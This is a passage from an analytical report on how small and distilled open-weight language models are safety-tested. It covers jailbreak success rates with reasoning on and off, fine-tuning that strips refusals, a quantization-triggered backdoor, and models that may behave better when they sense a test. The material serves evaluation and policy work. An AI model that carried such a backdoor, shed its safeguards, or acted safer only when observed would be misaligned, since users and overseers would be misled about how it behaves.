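Many recent models let users turn off the reasoning trace to save time. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the most detailed results on how this affects safety. SK Telecom built A.X K2, a Korean model, as part of a government project on sovereign AI. The company tested it with 224 adversarial prompts in Korean, written by its own annotators and by participants in an internal red-teaming event. In 78 per cent of the prompts, the attack builds up over several messages. GPT-5 judged whether each attack succeeded.

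The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Type of harm (number of prompts) | A.X K2 | A.X K1 | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (58) | 10.3 → 37.9 | 72.4 → 70.7 | 22.4 → 24.1 | 72.4 → 34.5 |
| Malicious use (57) | 15.8 → 52.6 | 61.4 → 75.4 | 22.8 → 24.6 | 71.9 → 42.1 |
| Unfair representation (30) | 16.7 → 26.7 | 56.7 → 63.3 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 80.0 → 56.7 |
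| Information and safety violations (28) | 10.7 → 14.3 | 53.6 → 53.6 | 25.0 → 17.9 | 57.1 → 35.7 |
| Misinformation and manipulation (51) | 7.8 → 23.5 | 47.1 → 54.9 | 11.8 → 7.8 | 49.0 → 39.2 |
| All (224) | 12.1 → 33.9 | 59.4 → 65.2 | 21.9 → 21.0 | 66.1 → 40.6 |

Thinking nearly tripled the success rate against A.X K2 and cut it by more than a third against GLM-5.1. The safest model was A.X K2 without thinking and Qwen3.5 with it. A buyer who read the results for only one mode could choose the wrong model for the other.

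These models have between 397 and 754 billion parameters, so the results can't be applied directly to a distilled model that runs on a single graphics card. For small models, the best evidence comes from Latif and colleagues, who tested four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1 to 52.8 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, from 31.7 to 40.8 at 1.7 billion, from 16.4 to 18.9 at 4 billion and from 18.3 to 20.0 at 8 billion. The rise at 8 billion could be chance. When the team also counted unsafe reasoning traces, the rate rose clearly at every size, by 5 to 13 percentage points.

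*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports similar rises on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 32.3 to 35.6 for the 14B model and 30.9 to 41.5 for the 32B. However, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SafeRBench* that thinking makes mid-sized models safer and the largest ones more dangerous. The disagreement may come from the prompts, since SafeRBench uses harmful queries sorted by severity, not jailbreaks. Either way, nobody can safely infer how a model behaves with thinking on from a test with thinking off, or vice versa.

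### What 224 prompts can establish, and what 50 can

A test uses a sample of the harmful requests that people might make, so another sample would give a somewhat different result. If a share $p$ of $n$ attacks succeeds, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For A.X K2 without thinking, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.121 \times 0.879}{224}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The true rate probably lies within about two standard errors, between 8 and 16 per cent. With thinking, the standard error is 3.2 points and the range is 28 to 40 per cent.

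The formula for comparing two models, used earlier for the 70B R1 student, gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference between the modes. The rise of 21.8 points is more than five times that, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Nor can chance plausibly explain GLM-5.1's fall. A.X K1's rise of 5.8 points is only 1.3 standard errors and may be due to chance, and Qwen3.5's change is a difference of two prompts. Results for single categories are even weaker evidence. For example, A.X K2's rise from 10.7 to 14.3 per cent on information and safety violations is an increase from three successful attacks to four.

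A tester can identify a very low or very high failure rate with only 50 prompts. If a model fails none of them, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 50 about one time in twenty. The Robust Intelligence team reported 100 per cent attack success against R1 on 50 prompts, so by the same reasoning the true rate for such attacks was probably at least 94 per cent. A test of this size would also usually detect a change as large as A.X K2's.

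It would usually miss a change like the one that Kaya found in Qwen2.5-3B. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt helps, because only the prompts on which they differ add to the uncertainty. If $b$ prompts change from safe to harmful and $c$ change the other way, the standard error of the change in the rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In Kaya's test, $b$ was 68, $c$ was 33 and $n$ was 562, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points, well below the measured rise of 6.2. With 50 prompts and the same proportions, the standard error would be 5.9 points, nearly as large as the rise. Kaya ran into this problem with 150 prompts, when the 4-bit model and a 16-bit reconstruction of it appeared to differ by 4 points, although they should have behaved almost identically. On the full set, the difference was 1.4 points.

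A null result from a small test therefore deserves little trust. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives the success rate of 96 jailbreaks against DeepSeek-V3.1 as 34.4 per cent without thinking and 25.0 per cent with it, a gap of nine prompts that could be due to chance. These calculations also account only for sampling error, not for a biased grader or for test prompts that differ from what people ask.

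### Weights that somebody has changed

A published safety result may no longer hold after a model is fine-tuned. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B R1 student and three hosted models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request in StrongREJECT, and the highest harmfulness score was 6 per cent. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 per cent and seldom refused. The hosted models' developers had restrictions on training data, but these didn't prevent the change.

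Murphy and colleagues think that a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the hosted models, but nobody can impose one on a downloaded model. They also warn against overinterpreting the scores. One altered version of the student scored above 93 per cent for harmfulness, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Murphy and colleagues suggest building models that stop working when someone tries to fine-tune them, and Latif and colleagues cite a 2025 method that trains safeguards to withstand later changes to the weights. Neither source shows such a defence working on a distilled reasoning model. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still expected that enough fine-tuning could undo any safeguard.

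A user can also end up with altered weights by accident. Experiments by Budathoki and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a firm's own harmless documents may weaken refusals. Downloading a ready-made copy is also risky. Kaya cites work by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes it. Testing the original would not reveal the bad behavior.

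### Servers open to the internet

Programs such as Ollama run a model as a small server, and a careless configuration can open that server to the whole internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), an internet-wide study of such servers, explains that scanners can find an exposed one immediately and that anyone can then use it. The owner may have chosen and tested the model for private use, but strangers whose intentions the owner doesn't know can now send it requests without an account.

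An exposed server may also end up running a different model from the one that was tested. The same interface lets outsiders download, create, copy and delete models on the server. Someone could replace the tested model with another under the same name, and the owner's applications would go on working with the replacement.

### Whether small models notice tests

Frontier models often notice that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Very little is known about whether small distilled models do this. None of the studies of small models above checked for it, although the R1 students' traces would make a basic check easy. A tester could count how often the traces mention an evaluation, then compare behaviour on benchmark prompts with behaviour on the same requests set in realistic conversations. A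 trace that doesn't mention a test wouldn't prove that the model hadn't noticed one, because models often leave out other influences on their answers.

A small model's test results can mislead because they depend on how the requests are worded. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1 per cent of the original requests and 91.5 per cent of those in the most effective style. The Qwen3 models reached at least 97.9 per cent with thinking and at least 92.6 per cent without. These are worst cases, chosen after all 20 styles had been tried, but a persistent user can also try many wordings.

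### What a test report would have to state

A local user could rely on a safety report if it allowed them to check that their own set-up matched the one tested. It would need to include:

- the exact file, its format and who made it, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), and the results for the original weights on the same prompts;
- the program and its version, the chat template, the system prompt, the temperature, the thinking mode, the format of the cache and the limit on length;
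- the number, language and source of the prompts, the number of samples for each, and how many verdicts changed in each direction between versions;
- separate results for traces and answers, with missing answers counted apart from refusals;
- the grader, and how often it agreed with people on answers from the quantized copy as well as the original;
- whether anyone tested the model after fine-tuning, and a warning that the other results no longer apply once a user has done so.

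A developer cannot test every copy that other people make, but it could publish its own 8-bit and 4-bit files with test results for each, along with the prompts and a program for repeating the test. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing any 4-bit copy with its original. The comparison need not take long, since Xu and colleagues report that their audit of a quantized model takes 35 minutes.

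## Can a small model do enough harm to need its own tests?

Small models can do everyday harm, such as giving bad medical advice or writing a convincing scam, which is enough to justify a modest test of each release. The case for expensive tests of severe misuse is weaker, since models that fit on one graphics card still trail the best ones by up to about a year. But they now match some of 2025's leading systems on tests of general ability, so a developer can't assume a small model is too weak for severe misuse.

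### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, measured the gap between the best open models that fit on a top gaming card and the best models of any kind. It estimated that, at 4 bits per weight, the RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters and its successor, the RTX 5090, up to about 40 billion. It then fitted a trend line to each group of models and calculated the average distance between the two lines.

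| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 |

For example, R1's 32B student scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025, the same as OpenAI's o1-mini four months earlier.

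The real gap is probably somewhat larger. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models of all sizes on 17 benchmarks. It finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch also left room on the card for only 8,000 tokens of text, although reasoning models can write 20,000. Most of its scores probably come from full-precision models, not the 4-bit copies that fit on the card.

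Epoch does not appear to have repeated this measurement, but its newer figures allow a rough update. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In February 2026 a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in Epoch AI's data. The best model of any kind had reached 144.6 by the end of March 2025, according to Epoch AI, about eleven months earlier. As a check, the leading model in February 2026 scored 156.6, and Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the gap was worth about

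$$\frac{156.6 - 144.9}{14} \times 12 \approx 10 \text{ months}.$$

Both estimates are uncertain. Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151, so the lag could be between about three and fourteen months.

Other rankings suggest that small models have kept up. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), a report from a benchmarking company, put Qwen3.5 27B level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting in April. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only eight months before. In August, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the company's index, one point below an open model with 753 billion parameters. (The company has since changed the tests in its index, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model 20, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.)

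Even smaller models are catching up with these. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses a separate scale, the Progress Index, on which K2 Horizon 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, scores 263 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scores 254. The highest score in that size range is 306.

The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that they lagged by four months on average. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Some large models run on expensive home equipment. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the score of the best model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026. The later model fits only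 with many of its weights stored at 2 bits. In Kadadekar's audit, this kind of compression did some of the worst damage to refusals among llama.cpp formats.

Small models are relatively good at using tools and relatively bad at remembering facts, which matters because different harms depend on different skills. In April, on a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. But Qwen beat GPT-5 by 55 to 46 on a set of tasks that require a model to act as an agent, and Gemma completed 36 per cent of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5 at its low setting.

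### Severe misuse

Making a biological or chemical weapon requires accurate specialist knowledge, which is where small models are weakest. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search tool can supply facts that a model hasn't retained.

A small model can now score high enough on general tests that its size alone doesn't rule out danger in biology and chemistry. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as "High" in both fields as a precaution and added safeguards to its service. Qwen3.5 27B has a similar overall score and runs on one card without those safeguards. The similar score doesn't show that it is equally dangerous, because a general index can hide a large weakness in biology. Only tests in biology and chemistry could settle the matter.

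For cyberattacks, the strongest evidence comes from open models that are far too large for a gaming graphics card. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. Epoch AI's list *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The list also describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

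These results suggest that small models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Open models trail by about four months overall but by six or seven in cyber capability. If the same ratio applies to models that fit on one card, their usual lag of 6 to 12 months would be roughly 10 to 19 months for hacking. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, so models that run on one card might have comparable ability in 2027. This extrapolation is crude. AISI describes Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps it has seen, so small models may take longer than usual to match it.

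Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that far fewer people can run a model of that class than can download it, because the hardware is expensive. This is a good argument about the largest open models, but the cheaper hardware needed for small models adds to their risk because many more attackers can run them, even though a small model can do less for each attacker.

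Zhou and colleagues' cyberattack test provides little evidence about how much harm a small model can do, because it measured whether the 70B model distilled from R1 would help, not whether its help would have worked.

### Everyday harm

Fraud requires fluent, friendly writing more than expert knowledge. The 70B student was less persuasive than R1 in Zhou and colleagues' phishing test, but a weaker model may still be good enough, because a fraudster running it at home could hold thousands of phishing conversations at almost no cost per attempt.

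A lack of ability contributes to other everyday harms. In Kini and colleagues' tests, for example, the smallest R1 student was the most prone to stereotyping. Poor factual knowledge also makes a small model more likely to invent a drug interaction or a legal deadline. The factual knowledge scores don't come from a medical test, so they don't measure how often this happens in a clinic, but there is no obvious reason why medicine would be an exception.

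Local settings can make simple mistakes much more common. Willison had a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B add pairs of numbers and write the answers in words. With reasoning turned off, it got 23.6 per cent of 5,070 sums right. Most of the sums involved large numbers, but even with two three-digit numbers it was wrong one time in ten. With reasoning turned on, it got 167 of 169 right. Someone who turns reasoning off to save time could get a wrong invoice total from an otherwise very capable model.

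Testing in proportion to capability works poorly for everyday harm. A weaker model needs less testing for help with weapons, but it may need more for medical advice. Marginal risk still matters, because the harm depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Someone who asks a small model about chest pain is worse off if they would otherwise have called a doctor, but may be better off if they had no other source of advice, even if the model is sometimes wrong.

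The harm from leaked personal data also depends on the setting. The leaks that Kini and colleagues found in R1 students would hardly matter to the only user of a model on a private machine, but they would matter a great deal if a clinic gave the model access to patient records and let the public ask it questions.

Tests for everyday harm should use the model as published, while tests for severe misuse have to assume that an attacker will modify it.

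### Training a model to do its worst

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, on that assumption. Most earlier studies had tested models as released. OpenAI instead tried to find the limit of what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning. In general terms, the method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a private copy of the model to stop refusing.
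2. It trains that copy further on tasks in a dangerous field, to make it as capable there as possible.
3. It measures the result with the same tests it uses for its strongest models.
4. It compares the score with those of models that people can already use, and decides whether to release the original.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way for biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did not outperform o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025, and did not substantially advance what open models could already do. OpenAI then released the original model but not the altered weights.

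According to OpenAI's model card, the altered model was gpt-oss-120b, which needs a data-centre card. The smaller gpt-oss-20b is better suited to home use, and Willison (2025) quotes Artificial Analysis calling it the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer card at the time. It would probably also have fallen short of o3, since it is the weaker of the two. This is the strongest argument for letting one test cover several models, with the developer testing the most capable model in a family in its most dangerous form and applying the result to the smaller ones.

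A developer today can't cite the gpt-oss result as evidence that its own small model would be harmless after malicious training. On Epoch's index, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scored within about two points of o3's 147, and newer small models have probably passed o3.

Thinking Machines Lab used a similar method in 2026 for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities, along with two other kinds of testing. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge, ordinary misuse, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access:

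- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considered both whether Inkling could do something new and whether the model's accessibility might make an existing harmful ability easier to use. The second question is especially relevant to small models, whose main attraction is that they are easy to run. However, as in other marginal-risk tests, the baseline for comparison shifts.

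Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. That is nearly seven times Epoch's limit for a single gaming card, so the model is not small in the sense used here. Neither company's study therefore directly measures the most harm a model built for home use could do.

Malicious training also requires skilled staff, dangerous test material and a secure place to keep the result. A developer with a few thousand dollars has none of these. Asking every hobbyist to create a dangerous model in order to measure it would probably do more harm than good. It makes more sense to limit the method to large developers and to small models with unexpectedly high scores.

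### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers test both the model they release and a version that never refuses, and report both results. Readers need both to know whether a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could have helped, and whether one that lacks the knowledge would refuse. The paper distinguishes four outcomes.

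| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Strong | Probably release the model safely, including as open weights |
| No | Weak | Perhaps release it, but improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Yes | Strong | Perhaps offer it as a restricted service, but not as open weights |
| Yes | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

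Many small distilled models probably belong in the second row, because they refuse inconsistently and have shown no sign of severe danger. Under this scheme, their developers could release them and treat the weak refusals as a warning about the next model.

However, the scheme leaves out everyday harm. Bowen and colleagues define harmful ability as being able to help cause large-scale harm to society, such as cybercrime or weapons. A model in the second row could still invent medical advice or help with fraud, so its refusals matter even if it has "no dangerous ability". A distilled model needs a separate line in the report for everyday harm, measured on the version that people will download.

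The version without safeguards may also be hard to identify. Bowen and colleagues note that developers often train a model for helpfulness and refusal together, which leaves no earlier copy without the refusals, so the developer has to make one. This should be easy to do with a student model that refuses little. If the weights are open, the test with safeguards should also leave out any filter that local users won't have.

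A developer can meet such a requirement and still tell readers very little. Meta summarised the weapons tests for its largest Llama 3.1 model in one sentence, which didn't make clear whether the tested version had safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want developers to say at least whether a model crossed a defined threshold, and to give approved government bodies the full methods and results when publishing them would be dangerous. They praise OpenAI's report on o1 for comparing the versions with and without safeguards in detail.

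### What the law requires of a 14B student

The strictest laws apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computation. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as $10^{25}$ operations for the EU's AI Act and $10^{26}$ for California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Distillation uses far less computation than either threshold.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The 14B R1 student has about 15 billion parameters. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples average 5,355 tokens, and three passes through them come to about 12.9 billion tokens. The cost is therefore about

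$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.29 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations},$$

which is more than 8,000 times below the EU threshold and more than 80,000 times below California's.

A regulator could reasonably count more than this. Generating the samples with R1 takes about two operations per token for each of the 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time. If DeepSeek discarded nine samples for every one it kept, this adds about $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Alibaba trained the starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 18 trillion tokens, which took about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The table adds these amounts one at a time.

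| Computation included | Running total (operations) | Share of the EU threshold (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.01 |
| plus writing the samples | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.04 |
| plus pretraining the starting model | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 16 |
| plus training the teacher | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 56 |

Even the most generous total falls short, though a student of a larger teacher could exceed the EU threshold if the teacher's training were counted, as in the last row. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5's training is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$. But the law does not clearly require counting the teacher's training. An explanatory recital to the AI Act includes computation for generating synthetic data in a model's total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, but does not mention the training of the model that generated the data.

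The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set a rule of thumb that anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Qwen2.5-14B, a third is about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. DeepSeek's distillation used less than a hundredth of that, even counting the computation used to write the samples. By this measure, DeepSeek would have no new duties as a result of the distillation, although it changed the model's behaviour most.

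The original developer of a small model can still have some obligations. The same guidelines use $10^{23}$ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The Act excuses open-source releases from part of these duties. The Commission can also place a model below $10^{25}$ operations under the strictest rules if it judges the model capable enough, and it can change the threshold.

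The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but that the framework does not appear to cover open models.

Training computation is also an increasingly poor guide to capability. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and the June 2023 version scores 122 on Epoch's index. The May 2025 version of R1 took about a fifth as many operations and scores 142. A threshold of $10^{25}$ operations therefore covers GPT-4 but misses R1, the more capable model. Distillation makes computation an even poorer guide, because the student gains abilities produced by the computation used to train another model.

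### Would lower thresholds be worth the burden?

Lowering the thresholds would burden small developers, possibly for little benefit. At realistic speeds, distilling the 14B student would take about 800 hours on one data-centre processor, which would cost around $2,000 to rent for that time. A testing programme like Inkling's, with four outside organisations, would cost many times more than the model. Small developers might stop publishing or publish anonymously, and those with bad intentions would ignore the rule. Tse and colleagues are also concerned about this burden.

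This is a strong objection to putting small models under the rules for frontier models, but a much weaker one to requiring a compact test. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 prompts and allows 5,000 tokens for each response. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes

$$2 \times (1.5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{7}) = 7.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations},$$

less than a thousandth of the cost of training the student. Generating text uses a processor less efficiently than training does, and a grading model adds to the bill, but the total would still be small. The greater costs are in choosing suitable prompts, checking the grader and interpreting the results, and a shared public test suite would reduce them.

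A compact test would mainly benefit people who use the model as published, such as a small business deciding whether to trust it with customers' details. It would do little to stop a determined attacker.

A rule based on the developer's size or the number of downloads could separate DeepSeek from a hobbyist, but a threshold based on computation can't, because both can distil a 14B model for about the same price. DeepSeek already had the prompts and the grading method for R1, so testing six more models with them would have added little to its costs. A hobbyist's model that unexpectedly becomes popular is a harder case. A regulator could require test results only after downloads pass a certain number, but by then many people would already have copies.

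## Which releases are safety-tested, and by whom?

The documentation for most popular open-weight models mentions safety, but often only as a general warning. It is unclear how many small models anyone has tested, because the available surveys count what developers write about safety, not the tests they run. Some researchers suspect that regional releases get less safety testing. A 2025 study of ten models gives this some support, but its safety test was narrow, and some regional developers have since published detailed results, including poor ones.

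### Safety terms in model cards

In the largest recent survey, Sungwon Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card. The team searched the cards for safety terms based on risk categories from the US standards agency NIST, and found at least one term in the cards of 376 models, or 75.2 per cent of the 500.

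A model card can contain a safety term without reporting a safety test. A card would count as containing one if it gave refusal rates on three benchmarks with the prompts attached, but also if it only warned that "this model may generate harmful content" or said that nobody had checked the model for bias.

The figures for individual categories suggest that many matches have little to do with testing. Terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256 models, and terms about harmful bias for only 183. Developers probably didn't run more weapons tests than bias tests, since bias tests are cheap and publicly available, while weapons tests need specialists and dangerous material.

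The amount of safety documentation in a model card depended mainly on who wrote it. Meta's and Google's cards had many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, about a fifth of the sample, had few. This matters for distillation because developers often build student models on Qwen weights, as DeepSeek did for four of its six distilled models. Downloads did not predict how much safety documentation a model had, but all 500 models were popular, so the survey can't show whether obscure ones are documented worse.

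Sungwon Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models they used to develop their own, whether through distillation, synthetic data or automated feedback. They give no percentage. This lack of disclosure makes it even harder to tell how many distilled models have been safety-tested, since one would first have to find out which models are distilled.

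Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, applied a stricter measure to 100 Hugging Face cards, rating each card's treatment of a topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90 per cent of cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The samples differ, but a figure lower than 75.2 per cent is to be expected from a measure that requires some discussion of evaluation rather than just a keyword. The share of cards with usable safety results must be lower still.

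A model card can also omit tests that took place, because developers may put the results in a technical report or a blog post. Developers also use different section names for the same kind of information. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the cards and the documents of five leading developers, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

Researchers built a program that searches public sources for each model and has three language models vote on how fully the developer has documented each topic. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The models could earn 200 points, four each, for documenting tests of deceptive behaviour, and they lost 148. They lost 124 of 200 points on invented facts and 116 of 200 on child safety. Several large developers scored around 80 per cent overall, while smaller providers ranged from 40 to 65 per cent.

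These scores measure documentation, so a developer who fully documents terrible results scores higher than one who tests carefully but publishes little. Red-teaming results are worth only one point out of 100, compared with four for describing the architecture.

### What ten leading developers report

For a review published in August 2026, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten language models. They chose the most popular model, as of October 2025, from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released a language model that year. They looked for five safeguards that matter particularly for open-weight models because users can't simply switch them off.

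| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies traceable | 0 |

The single tampering test was OpenAI's on gpt-oss, though Thinking Machines Lab has since described another, for Inkling. Of the six mentions of data curation, those from Alibaba and Google are only one to three sentences long, and some of the longer ones describe adding safety examples late in training rather than removing dangerous text from the start.

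Four of the ten reports mentioned none of the five safeguards. They cover DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, the Korean reasoning model EXAONE Deep and a research model called LLaDA. DeepSeek published its own safety tests of R1, but the table omits them because they would be the same for a hosted model. Casper and colleagues also exclude the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released, which a local user can leave out. They stress that a safeguard missing from a report may still exist.

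The review therefore supports only the conclusion that even leading developers rarely publish worst-case tests of open weights. It provides little evidence about how often they run ordinary tests.

### Ten models and six languages

A regional developer might be expected to test less than these ten. It usually has a smaller budget, and its main selling point is that the model knows the local language and culture. Kyubyung Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, suspected that this focus leads developers to neglect safety. (The two Chaes lead different teams, both with members at Seoul National University.)

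The team found no agreed definition of a sovereign model, so it wrote one. A sovereign model is developed mainly by a domestic company or institution, usually with ties to national policy or public money. The developer chooses data to reflect the country's language and values, and presents the model as an alternative to the dominant English-centred ones. This definition is broad enough to include Alibaba's Qwen2 and the models of the French company Mistral.

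The ten models were:

- GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B from the United States, as comparisons
- Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model and Ministral 8B from France
- Qwen2 72B and Qwen2 7B from China
- HyperClovaX and Exaone 3 7.8B from South Korea
- Typhoon 8B from Thailand and Nordic-Llama3 8B from Sweden, both derived from Llama 3

All ten are chat models from 2024. None is a distilled reasoning model, so the results can only suggest what to look for in newer releases.

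The team first tested whether regional models answer questions about their own countries more accurately. It collected 787 multiple-choice questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian, many of them from citizenship tests and school and civil-service exams. GPT-4o scored highest in every language except Chinese, where both Qwen2 models beat it. Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent on the Thai questions, compared with 47.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Nordic-Llama3 scored 61.4 per cent on the Norwegian questions, compared with 62.4 per cent for Llama 3.

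Native speakers also rated written answers from 1 to 5. For cultural fit in Norwegian, Nordic-Llama3 scored 1.8, Llama 3 8B 2.9 and GPT-4o 5.0, though only two Norwegian speakers took part. The locally developed models did better in Korean. HyperClovaX scored 72 per cent on the Korean questions, compared with 57 per cent for Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, and Exaone was the best of the small models.

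A country can't assume that a local model will reflect local conditions more accurately or be safer for local people.

### The misuse test

For the safety test, Kyubyung Chae and colleagues wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five subjects: crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm or dangerous advice, and sensitive history. They put these to the models directly, then inserted each one into 75 jailbreak templates from GPTFuzzer, a public tool, which gave 750 disguised requests per model. They did not test GPT-4o or HyperClovaX in this way, but they added the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

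| Model | Direct requests that drew a harmful answer (of 10) | Jailbreaks that succeeded (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 32.3 |
| Typhoon 8B | 1 | 34.0 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | 1 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 123B | 2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 61.5 |
| Nordic-Llama3 8B | 5 | 70.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2 | 73.6 |

Every sovereign model was at least twice as easy to jailbreak as the Llama models. The paper links this to smaller companies with limited global reach, but Alibaba is a large company that operates globally. A simpler explanation is that Meta's models may have resisted these attacks unusually well. Llama was the only family tested that the team did not class as sovereign, so the results can't separate the effect of being a regional model from that of not being made by Meta. Including GPT-4o would have helped to separate the two.

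The comparison of Llama 3 8B with the two models derived from it is more informative. Attacks succeeded about twice as often against Typhoon and more than four times as often against Nordic-Llama3, which also gave harmful answers to half of the undisguised requests. This looks like the loss of refusals that further training can cause even when the training data is harmless. However, the paper describes the two models in some places as fine-tuned from Llama 3 and in others as further pretrained, and it doesn't make clear whether their developers started from the pretrained weights or from the Instruct version used in the comparison. If they started from the pretrained weights, the models would have had no safety training to lose, as with the smaller R1 students.

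The sample is also smaller than 750 suggests, because it contains only ten different requests. If a model is willing to explain how to make a fake identity document, many of the 75 templates will probably get that answer out of it. Statisticians allow for such clustering with an effective sample size,

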